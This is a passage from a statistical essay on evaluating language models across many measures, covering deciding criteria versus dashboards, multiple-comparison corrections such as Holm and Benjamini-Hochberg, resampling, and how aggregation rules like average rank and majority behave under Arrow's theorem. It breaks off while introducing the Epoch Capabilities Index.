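Many evaluators have good reasons to prefer a dashboard of measures to a single main one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark that scored 30 language models on accuracy and on qualities such as calibration, robustness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The paper argues that people should evaluate AI on many measures. Most earlier benchmarks had concentrated on accuracy and left other qualities to separate datasets, if they covered them at all. A main measure can therefore influence what else researchers measure. If everyone ranks models by accuracy, few developers will have a reason to find out how toxic their models are.

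People also use a public benchmark to make different decisions. A hospital, a bank and a games studio may all read the same table, and each would weigh errors, speed and cost differently. Even the doctors who suggested cut-offs for the ovarian cancer model disagreed widely. Any criterion the publisher chose would be wrong for many readers and might suit none exactly.

One number can also hide harm to a group of people. The chatbot gained 2.8 points overall but probably did worse for customers who don't write in English, and the company noticed only because it had thought of them beforehand. Kline and colleagues ask for results by subgroup for this reason. The same concern motivates model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limits, often with results for different groups.

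People also learn to raise whatever number decides their success, including in ways that help nobody. Even without bad intentions, a team that makes hundreds of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the criterion will slowly exploit its flaws. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, warns that a search engine judged on revenue alone could end up covered in advertisements.

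The argument is strongest for safety, where one bad result may be enough to reject a model. Ng describes a cat app whose more accurate classifier occasionally lets pornographic images through. No gain in accuracy makes up for that, yet the team's chosen measure ranked that classifier first. A general-purpose language model could do far more serious harm, and evaluators can't list all the possible harms in advance. Anthropic's audit covers 60 behaviours partly because nobody knows which of them will be a problem.

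### Which situations favour which

Some of these objections apply only to an evaluator who reports one number and hides the rest. The telephone company can publish all 20 scores, so that a reader with other priorities can weigh them differently. With the dashboard, someone still has to choose a criterion, either the reader or whoever writes the summary.

When no model is best on every measure, someone has to decide which differences matter. Krishnamachari recommends plotting trade-offs and discarding any model that another one matches or beats on every measure. This works well with two or three measures, but it doesn't eliminate any of the three classifiers in Ng's table. With 20 independent measures and two equally good models, the chance that one of them wins on all 20 is about 1 in 500,000.

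Guardrails protect subgroups and catch known dangers better than an average can, because a strong score elsewhere can't make up for a failure. But to have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged chatbot stays within a three-point limit, the company needs about 4,400 conversations per version from the group in question. Protecting ten such groups would take 44,000 per version. For a group with only 200 customers, the company could do little more than report the result and read the conversations. Diagnostics broken down by group are still useful for a group that small, as long as nobody treats their ups and downs as firm findings.

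The worry that developers will optimise for the deciding criterion has only a partial answer. Limits on other measures rule out some ways of gaming it, and a dashboard offers no real protection, since developers can work on whichever columns the press quotes. But every criterion is a proxy for something else. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, a later chapter of the same textbook, expect to revise a criterion several times. Ng tells teams to change theirs as soon as it ranks the wrong model first. That is good advice during development, but in a final comparison the new criterion should apply only to the next test, on new data, because otherwise the evaluator is choosing a measure after seeing which model wins.

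A deciding criterion is the better choice when someone has to launch, buy or approve a model, or wants to claim that one model is better than another. A dashboard of measures is better for publishers whose readers have different needs, researchers who don't yet know what matters, and auditors looking for unexpected faults. Many projects need a dashboard first, to find out what can go wrong, and then a criterion to make the decision.

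A safety review may have nothing to maximise, in which case the criterion can be a list of limits that the model must meet. For harms that nobody foresaw, the evaluator can also agree in advance that an unplanned finding may block a launch but never justify launching a model that failed the criterion. This can't increase the chance of launching a model that is no better than the old one, because it adds no new way to pass. It does produce false alarms. With 60 independent measures and two identical models, there is a 78% chance that at least one measure looks significantly worse for the new model. If the finding isn't obviously serious, the evaluator should hold the launch and repeat that test on fresh data before rejecting the model.

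## Correcting the tests that remain

An evaluator who has named a deciding criterion may still want to draw conclusions from the other measures. Whether the tests on those measures need a correction depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

To claim that a new model is better on at least one of 20 measures, the evaluator has to correct for multiple comparisons, because 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. A claim about the one measure named in advance needs no correction.

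A claim that the model is better on all 20 measures doesn't need a correction either. If the model is really no better on one of them, the claim can succeed only if that measure passes by luck, and a single test already limits the chance of that to 2.5%. But requiring success on every measure lowers power, the chance of detecting a real improvement. In an FDA example, a trial with an 80% chance of showing a real effect on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of showing both, so the agency recommends planning for about 90% on each. It rejects relaxing the 5% level to 6% or 7% instead, because each endpoint is important enough to need proper evidence of its own.

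A harmless change is also more likely to fail at least one guardrail when there are more of them. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent guardrails, it has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing them all. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs a 98.9% chance on each, which takes about 40% more test items or users. The loss is smaller when the guardrails are related, because a change then tends to pass or fail them together.

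### Three corrections on the same 20 p-values

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 20 measures and gets p-values of 0.0008, 0.0021, 0.0027, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.046 and twelve above 0.05. All eight results below 0.05 favour the new model. If the models were equally good and the measures independent, eight or more of the 20 results would be significant only about three times in a million. Some of the differences are therefore almost certainly real, and the evaluator needs to work out which.

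The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a difference counts as real only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Two measures meet this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 5%, because that chance can't be larger than the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.0025 = 5%.

Holm's correction relaxes the limit after each success:

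1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20. If it is below the limit, declare that difference real and continue.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/19, the one after that with 0.05/18, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. That measure fails, and so do all those after it.

Three measures pass. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, even though Holm's limits are looser than Bonferroni's. Suppose that 12 of the 20 measures have no real difference. When the first of these passes Holm's correction, all 12 have yet to pass, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/12. The chance that any of the 12 p-values falls below 0.05/12 is at most 5%. Every measure that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, so Holm is the better choice unless the evaluator needs simple confidence intervals.

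The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on up to 20 × 0.05/20.
3. Find the last one in the list that is below its limit. Declare that difference real, along with every difference that has a smaller p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
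|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.0025, pass | 0.0025, pass | 0.0025, pass |
| 0.0021 | 0.0025, pass | 0.0026, pass | 0.0050, pass |
| 0.0027 | 0.0025, fail | 0.0028, pass | 0.0075, pass |
| 0.009 | 0.0025, fail | 0.0029, fail | 0.0100, pass |
| 0.012 | 0.0025, fail | Fail (already stopped) | 0.0125, pass |
| 0.021 | 0.0025, fail | Fail (already stopped) | 0.0150, fail |
| 0.034 | 0.0025, fail | Fail (already stopped) | 0.0175, fail |
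| 0.046 | 0.0025, fail | Fail (already stopped) | 0.0200, fail |
| Total passing | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Benjamini-Hochberg allows more false positives in exchange for more discoveries. Over many batteries, on average at most 5% of the declared differences will be false. That rate does not apply to each difference separately, and the fifth measure on the list is much weaker evidence than the first. A developer who quotes one favourite from the list loses the guarantee. The procedure suits finding diagnostics worth investigating, but Holm is safer for a claim that readers will act on.

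The measure with a p-value of 0.021 fails all three corrections. Its corrected p-value, which has to be below 0.05, is 0.42 with Bonferroni, 0.32 with Holm and 0.07 with Benjamini-Hochberg. If the evaluator had named it in advance as the deciding criterion, it would have passed at 0.021 with no correction. Without a named criterion, the same data need correction because the evaluator would have been equally willing to report a significant result on any of the other 19 measures.

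### Measures that depend on one another

Bonferroni's correction is valid however the tests are related, as Williams points out, and so is Holm's. With 20 independent tests of equally good models, the Bonferroni limit gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive, close to the 5% allowed. If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.8, the chance falls to about 1.8%, so the correction is still valid but much stricter than necessary.

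Hochberg's procedure uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value and works down until one is within its limit. It always finds at least as many differences as Holm's, and here both find three. The FDA warns that it can produce too many false positives when some tests are negatively correlated. This could happen with precision and recall, since lowering a model's cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision.

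The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is valid for independent tests. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it is also valid under a form of positive dependence, and gave a stricter version for tests with any kind of dependence. The stricter version divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, which is about 3.6. None of the 20 p-values above passes it. Holm's correction is the better choice in that case. It is valid under any dependence, and the false discovery rate can never be higher than the family-wise error rate, so its three discoveries meet both standards.

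Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, study e-values as another option for researchers who test many combinations of treatments and outcomes. An e-value averages at most 1 when there is no real difference, so in that case it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. E-values can control the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests, but usually with less power. One common rule for converting a p-value is e = 1/(2√p), which turns 0.0008 into 17.7, too low to pass the threshold of 20 even if it were the only test. Rognon-Vael and Rossell found that converting p-values worked better than the two other kinds of e-value they tried, but they recommend e-values mainly for large samples.

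### Resampling the test items

When all the measures come from the same test items, the evaluator can estimate how they vary together and use this to set a fairer limit. The FDA's guidance includes this approach, which Westfall and Young described in 1993. For two models that have labelled the same 1,000 blood cells, it can work as follows:

1. Compute the difference between the models on each of the 20 measures.
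2. Draw 1,000 cells at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both models' answers for each cell, and recompute all 20 differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. How much a difference varies across the repeats gives its standard error.
4. In each repeat, subtract the original difference on each measure from the new one and divide by the standard error. Keep only the largest of the 20 results, ignoring plus and minus signs.
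5. Find the value that only 5% of these 10,000 largest results exceed. This is the critical value.
6. Divide each original difference by its standard error, and declare it real if the result is above the critical value.

Subtracting the original differences in step 4 leaves only the variation due to chance. The largest result in each repeat then shows how good the best measure can look by chance alone. If the measures are closely related, they move together and the largest result is smaller. The table gives the critical value for 20 measures when every pair of differences has the same correlation.

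| Correlation | Critical value | Equivalent limit for the p-value | How many of the 20 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.02 | 0.0026 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.65 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.48 | 0.013 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 8 |

In a real battery the correlations vary from pair to pair, and resampling accounts for them without the evaluator having to estimate each one. It also works for F1 and the area under the ROC curve, which can't go into a paired t-test because they have no score for a single item.

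Keeping both models' answers together in step 2 makes the comparison paired. In the earlier blood-cell example, pairing reduced the standard error of the difference from 1.75 points to 1.0, as much as testing about three times as many cells would. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests requires only about 1.9 times as many cells to keep the same power. An evaluator who pairs and corrects would therefore detect more real differences than one who does neither.

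The critical value also gives simultaneous confidence intervals, which have a 95% chance of all containing the true differences. Each interval extends that many standard errors on either side of the measured difference. For the two-point lead in the blood-cell example, the ordinary interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between the measures, the simultaneous interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7, and Bonferroni's runs from −1 to 5. Simultaneous intervals are especially useful on a dashboard, because readers can pick out any measure they like and the 95% already allows for that choice.

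The FDA says that resampling usually needs large samples and that its assumptions are hard to check in small ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 cells are infected, recall depends on those 50, so resampling may poorly estimate how much recall varies.

The evaluator also has to resample independent units. Williams describes a test with 20,343 one-second examples from videos of mice. They came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a short clip, and neighbouring seconds were very similar, so Williams averaged each combination and treated it as one observation. Someone resampling these data should draw whole clips, because treating the seconds as independent would make the standard errors far too small, and no correction for multiple tests would fix that.

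### Testing in a fixed order

An evaluator can avoid dividing the 5% among the measures by putting them in order before seeing any results. In the FDA's fixed-sequence method, a company tests the endpoints in order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A false positive can't occur until the company reaches an endpoint on which the drug has no effect, and that endpoint has at most a 5% chance of passing.

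The order of the tests matters. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has one of 0.001. The company can't claim an effect on either, although Bonferroni would have allowed it to claim one on the second. Putting the second endpoint first after seeing the results would again raise the chance of a false positive.

Gatekeeping, a related approach, tests whole groups of measures in order. Suppose the deciding criterion is the measure with a p-value of 0.021. It passes at 5%, so the evaluator can use the full 5% again for the other 19. With Holm's correction, the limits are 0.05/19, 0.05/18 and 0.05/17, and the p-values of 0.0008, 0.0021 and 0.0027 all pass. The evaluator can make four claims, including one about the deciding criterion, whereas applying Holm to all 20 measures would allow only three.

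If the deciding criterion had been one of the 12 measures above 0.05, the evaluator could claim nothing. To guard against this, the evaluator can split the 5% in advance, with 3% for the criterion and 2% for the other 19 measures. If the criterion fails, the smallest of the other p-values is tested against 0.02/19, or about 0.001, so the measure with 0.0008 still passes. If the criterion passes, its 3% moves to the other measures, and the evaluator can make the same four claims as before. The FDA accepts such schemes if the company fixes the shares and the rules for moving them before it sees the data.

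An early failure isn't much of a drawback when a later success would be useless without the earlier ones. The telephone company has little reason to care whether a new chatbot has a better tone if it doesn't solve more problems. When an evaluator can't say which of several benefits is most likely or most important, Holm's correction is safer than guessing an order.

### Success measures and guardrails in one rule

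Online experiments often combine claims about "at least one" measure with claims about "all" of them. At Spotify, Schultzberg and colleagues use a rule that recommends launching a change only if four conditions hold:

- at least one success measure improves significantly;
- every guardrail stays within its limit;
- no measure gets significantly worse;
- no check on the experiment itself finds a fault.

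Only the success measures give a useless change several chances to pass, so Spotify divides the 5% significance level by the number of success measures and tests each guardrail at the full 5%. But with ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a good change would pass all ten less than 11% of the time. Spotify therefore divides the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change, usually 20%, among the guardrails and the success test. It also allows for false alarms from the other checks. With five guardrails, each test needs about 97% power, which takes roughly twice as many users per guardrail as 80% power.

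Schultzberg and colleagues checked the rule in a simulation with five success measures and five guardrails, all independent. The table shows how often the rule approved a change.

| Design | Change that improves all five success measures | Change that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26% | 4.7% |
| Dividing the 5% among all ten tests | 32% | 1.6% |
| Spotify's correction | 86% | 4.2% |

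Dividing the 5% among all ten tests blocks about two-thirds of good changes. With no correction, the rate of false approvals is low, but this is misleading because it depends on underpowered guardrails that block about two-thirds of all changes, useful or not. When the guardrails rose and fell together and the success measures did not, the uncorrected rule approved useless changes 11% of the time.

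Spotify uses Bonferroni for the success measures even though Holm is more powerful. Confidence intervals that match Holm's correction are complicated, and some have no upper or lower limit, which makes them hard to explain to product teams. Schultzberg and colleagues find that teams leave guardrails out of the experiment's plan when they would need too many users, but still consider those measures when deciding whether to launch.

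### Choosing the family

Every correction depends on which tests the evaluator counts as the family. The family should include every test that would have supported the claim if it had come out well. If the claim is that a model is better at coding, the family includes all the coding benchmarks the evaluator ran. A claim that the model beats at least one of three rivals on at least one of 20 measures has a family of 60 tests.

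Dividing the tests into smaller families makes it easier for each test to reach significance. If an evaluator splits 20 independent measures into four families and holds the family-wise error rate in each at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive overall is about 19%. This is reasonable if the four families answer separate questions, but not if the evaluator will take the headline from whichever family produces a significant result.

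With Benjamini-Hochberg, adding tests can also help a weak result pass. Suppose the evaluator adds five measures that the new model is certain to win, such as near-copies of its best one, each with a tiny p-value. The measure with a p-value of 0.021 is now 11th out of 25, so its limit is 11 × 0.05/25 = 0.022, and it passes. This trick doesn't work with Holm, because after the five certain wins, the remaining measures have the same limits as before.

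In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about how they chose a family of tests to correct together. Biologists often choose among trained models by scoring them on validation data, even when they will use the chosen model on quite different data. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether an easily computed measurement of a network's internal activity could improve this choice. They fixed the main settings in a protocol file before the first confirmatory run, and named squared error on the new data as the main measure.

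They applied Holm's correction separately within four kinds of test family: the main comparisons, a descriptive set for each condition (a combination of a dataset and a way of splitting it), checks on other measures, and tests of automated search. In the main comparisons, which covered four conditions, combining the new measurement with validation scores significantly improved the choice in three and made it worse in the fourth.

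Nagarsekar and colleagues left out a fifth condition because its validation data already differed from its training data. They admit that one of the four they kept has the same property, so they also report results with the fifth included. The harm is still significant in those results, but only one of the three improvements is. Their corrected p-values imply uncorrected values of about 0.009, 0.023 and 0.047 for the improvements. In a family of four tests, Holm's correction multiplies these by 3, 2 and 1, so all three stay below 0.05. In a family of five, it multiplies them by 4, 3 and 2, which gives 0.036, 0.069 and 0.094.

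Two of the three improvements therefore depended on a debatable decision about one condition. Readers can see this only because Nagarsekar and colleagues said which tests were in the family and reported the alternative.

The same study includes an example of an error that no correction would catch. Used alone, the new measurement beat validation in all 20 repeats of one condition, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The difference in squared error was real, but the networks the measurement selected gave nearly the same prediction for every input. That happened to produce a low squared error on that dataset, but it made the networks useless for ranking proteins.

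### The dispute over whether to adjust

Some researchers think corrections do more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers shouldn't adjust for multiple comparisons, because avoiding false positives means missing more real effects. For example, if a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests cuts that chance to 41%.

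Rothman also objected that routine adjustment treats chance as the default explanation for everything in a dataset, even though scientists study nature because they expect to find regularities. The 20 p-values support his objection to some extent, since chance is a very poor explanation for eight small ones. But Holm's correction holds the family-wise error rate at 5% even if most of the differences are real, so it doesn't assume that every difference is due to chance.

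A related complaint is that the penalty seems arbitrary, because a researcher who reports 20 measures in one paper faces a stricter significance threshold than one who spreads them over 20 papers. Defining the family of tests by the claim they support answers part of this complaint, since 20 separate claims can each have their own test. But it doesn't help a reader who sees only the one paper that succeeded.

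Rothman's advice makes sense for exploration. A developer looking for faults should probably follow up a p-value of 0.021, since a second test on new data is easy to run and a missed fault may be serious. The advice is much less convincing for a launch announcement, because the developer would have quoted whichever of the 20 measures came out best.

Williams quotes a different argument from Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), who say they seldom worry about false positives because they rarely believe that a difference is exactly zero. Two models that differ at all will probably differ slightly on everything, so the useful questions are which is better and by how much. Exact ties do occur, though, as when researchers entered two copies of the same model on Chatbot Arena. Even if no difference is exactly zero, the best of 20 small differences will still look larger than it is.

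Their solution is a hierarchical model, which estimates all the differences together and pulls each one towards the average. In a simple version, the formula is

adjusted difference = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (observed difference − average),

where s is the standard error and τ is how much the true differences vary from one benchmark to another. Suppose s is one point, the average difference is zero, and the new model leads by three points on its best benchmark. If τ is half a point, the adjusted lead is only 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.5. If τ is two points, it is 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 4.2.

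The hierarchical model estimates τ from the data. If the observed differences vary little more than they would by chance, τ must be small and the adjustment is strong. Bonferroni would leave the lead at three points in both cases and widen the interval to about 0 to 6. The hierarchical model is more useful to someone who wants to know how much better the new model is, because it corrects the exaggeration in the best score.

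But it works only when the differences are comparable. Williams says that losses on different tasks need to be on a common scale, and it would make little sense to pull a difference in running time towards a difference in accuracy. Pulling dissimilar results together can also hide a real effect. Rognon-Vael and Rossell describe a similar failure, in which a simple summary of many analyses suggested that technology use had almost no link with teenagers' well-being, because a near-zero result for television had diluted a larger one for mobile phones. The estimate of τ is also poor when there are only a few benchmarks.

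Using Bayesian statistics doesn't remove the problem by itself. When Williams compares two models on one task with an uninformative prior, the Bayesian interval is identical to the ordinary one, so picking the best of 20 such intervals is just as misleading. Williams also uses a "region of practical equivalence", a range of differences too small to matter, which does help. Suppose the evaluator calls a model better only if there is a 95% probability that it leads by more than one point. With a standard error of one point and 20 independent measures, the chance of a false win falls from 40% to about 8%.

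Hierarchical models work well when the benchmarks are similar and the evaluator mainly wants to estimate how large the differences are. Holm's correction or resampling is better when the benchmarks are dissimilar, or when a regulator or customer wants a firm limit on the chance of a false claim.

### What language-model evaluators do

There seems to be no published count of how many language-model evaluations correct for multiple comparisons, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. Miller (2024) wrote in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the literature on evaluating language models had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. Miller gave formulas for standard errors and for comparing two models, which evaluators need before they can make any correction. Evaluators who don't report standard errors are unlikely to be applying Holm's correction.

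Official guidance is still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists analysing and reporting results as one of the draft's three parts but doesn't mention multiple comparisons. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published by an international group in July, also covers automated evaluations, but not how to interpret the results.

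In a second NIST document, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply generalised linear mixed models, a type of hierarchical model, to the scores of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models estimate how difficult each item is, and NIST reports that they often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods. Better standard errors make every later test more reliable, but they do not stop an evaluator from calculating 20 scores and reporting only the best one.

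The need for corrections may grow as evaluators build larger test batteries. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework, released by NIST in August, that helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on standard tests. An organisation that chooses its own tests can match them to its needs, but it also has to decide which results would count as success. Which tests it corrects together as a family will depend on that decision.

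## Combining many measures into one score or ranking

An evaluator can use an aggregation rule to combine all the measures into one score or ranking instead of testing each measure separately. If the evaluator fixes the rule before seeing the results, they can decide by the combined score without correcting for multiple comparisons. But sensible rules can lead to different choices of best model, because they are based on different assumptions about the measures.

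### Three models under four rules

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements with data from HELM, which reports several measures for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The table shows results for three older models on one subject, Formal Logic. Lower is better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
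| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and averages the results. If the measures use different units, such as seconds and percentages, the evaluator must first put them on a common scale, for example by giving the best model on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0. On that scale, with equal weights, GPT-4 scores 0.61, GPT-3.5 0.49 and Qwen1.5 0.45.

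This rule assumes that a good score on one measure makes up for a bad score on another, at a rate the evaluator knows. Equal weights also assume such a rate. Here, 25 points of accuracy count as much as 0.17 seconds or one byte. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a better basis for weights. In its indexes for fields such as law and finance, the company weights each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks.

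Average rank needs no common scale because it uses only the order of the models on each measure. HELM uses the win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. Win rate gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties. Both methods count every step in rank equally, however small the difference in scores. On Formal Logic, each of the three models comes first once, second once and third once, so they all tie.

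Pairwise majority compares the models two at a time and prefers the one that is better on more measures:

- GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length.
- Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time.
- GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

The result is a cycle, so no ranking can match all three comparisons. Majority rule also ignores the size of the differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 despite being 25 points less accurate, because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are about a sixth of a byte shorter. Few users would consider those three differences equally important.

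Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count makes cycles sound more common than they are, because the search covered every set of three measures out of six and every set of three models out of about 22. A subject was counted if even one of its up to 30,800 combinations produced a cycle. When they used only accuracy, time and length, on 83 groups of models, ranking by majority was consistent in 81% of cases.

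The evaluator can also keep the measures separate and discard any model that another one beats outright, as Krishnamachari recommends. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) rank one method above another only if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none, and otherwise leave the two unranked. This requires no weights, but it eliminates none of the three models on Formal Logic. If the measures were unrelated, about 8 of 22 models would remain with three measures, and almost certainly all 22 would remain with twenty.

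### A third model can reverse the order of two others

For another subject, High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ordered the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, although neither model's scores had changed.

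Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Llama 2's speed is irrelevant to someone choosing between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, but the average rank depends on it. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if adding one model reversed the order of any of the 105 pairs among its top 15 models.

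Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, compared how often adding a system changes the order of two others under different ranking rules. They started with two random systems from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and added others one at a time, up to a total of 30. Under the Borda count, which is equivalent to average rank, a new system changed the order of the first two about eight times on average. This happened about three times under a rule based on majority comparisons and never under the plain mean.

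Average rank has an advantage when developers might cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. They assumed that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model would have to be trained on 22 tasks under the win rate, 13 under the mean and 12 under majority. The leader beats nearly every rival on nearly every task, so a middling model has to come first on almost every task to match its win rate. Under majority, coming first on half the tasks is usually enough.

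### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. It works the same way with measures as voters. With at least three models and two measures, no rule based only on rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

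- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the measures.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if one model is better than another on every measure, it also ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how each measure orders those two, and not on any other model.
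- Non-dictatorship: no single measure always determines the overall order.

Majority fails the second condition, as the Formal Logic cycle shows, and average rank fails the fourth, as World History shows. An evaluator who names one measure as the deciding criterion makes it a dictator, but this does little harm if the evaluator had a good reason for choosing that measure.

The theorem does not apply to a weighted mean, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order, but a weighted mean requires scores that are comparable across measures. Rescaling each measure between its best and worst model can also make the order of two models depend again on which other models are included. If someone added a fourth model that took five seconds per answer on Formal Logic, the original three would all score between 0.96 and 1 on time, and time would hardly affect their order.

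### When majority ranking works

Gordienko and colleagues reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so an evaluator can often give up the first condition and keep the other four. For example, it is enough for the rankings to be single-peaked, a pattern the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if an evaluator can arrange the models along a line so that each measure has one best model, and the others get worse on that measure the further they are from it in either direction. Models arranged from small to large might fit this pattern, with the smallest being the fastest and the largest the most accurate.

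With three models, the condition simply means that at least one of them is never last. On Formal Logic each model is last on something, so the condition fails. It holds for three models on another subject, Human Aging:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

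Each measure has a different winner, but GPT-4-0613 is never last. By majority it beats both of the others, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106.

This works for any odd number of measures. When the measures are ordered from left to right by where their best models fall on the line, the best model on the middle measure beats every other model on more than half of the measures. It beats any model to its left on the middle measure and every later one, and any model to its right on the middle measure and every earlier one. Removing this model and repeating the argument gives second place, and so on.

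Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, covering 83 groups of models and 42 sets of measures. In 1,426 settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. But 411 of the 1,426 used only accuracy measures, which naturally agree because they are four slightly different ways of checking the same answers. Among settings that included time or length, 33% were single-peaked on all subjects. About a third of the 1,426 had an even number of measures, for which Black's result gives no guarantee. When Gordienko and colleagues broke ties at random instead of alphabetically, the 41% fell to 30%.

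The number of models also matters. With three models and three measures, random rankings are single-peaked 78% of the time, so the 93% in the HELM data is only modestly higher. With nine models, random rankings are single-peaked 0.004% of the time, compared with 23% in the HELM data. Real measures therefore have much more structure than random ones, but an evaluator comparing many models usually can't rely on the rankings being single-peaked.

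Majority rule can still give a consistent ranking when the condition fails, so Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for cycles directly. If there is a cycle, the evaluator can look for a model that beats all the others. If there isn't one, the evaluator can make a shortlist in which every model beats every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets, with seven classifiers scored on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four datasets met one of their sufficient conditions, but 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. For 18 of the other 19, the shortlist had fewer than all seven classifiers.

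### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt found that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank the models, the less stable the benchmark's overall ranking is. For benchmarks that average scores, they imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score towards chance, which keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task has less influence on the average. They then searched for the combination of such changes that altered the final ranking most. For benchmarks that use the win rate, they added weaker models and checked whether the top fifth changed order.

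The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 or 0.77 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 or 0.50 for those that use the win rate, depending on how the change in ranking was measured. These figures describe the worst case, so ordinary changes should affect rankings less. But even when at least half of the answers on every task stayed intact, a model on one leaderboard of 100 could move about 45 places.

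A stable ranking doesn't always mean that a benchmark is good, because repeating the same task 100 times would also produce a perfectly stable ranking.

Disagreement between measures also limits how well one score can represent them. Sha and Zhao (2026) prove in *BenchScope* that if two measures have correlation ρ, no weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Equal weights on standardised scores reach this limit. Among 188 mostly well-known language models, the correlation between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark called MuSR was −0.64, so the limit is 0.42. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the correlation was about 0.5, so the limit is 0.87. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a combined score is more informative for comparing models of very different sizes than for choosing among similar ones.

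### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of these rules works well when models have taken different benchmarks, because a model tested only on hard ones gets a low average. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. Ho and colleagues described the method in the paper that also tested for selective reporting. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

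score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

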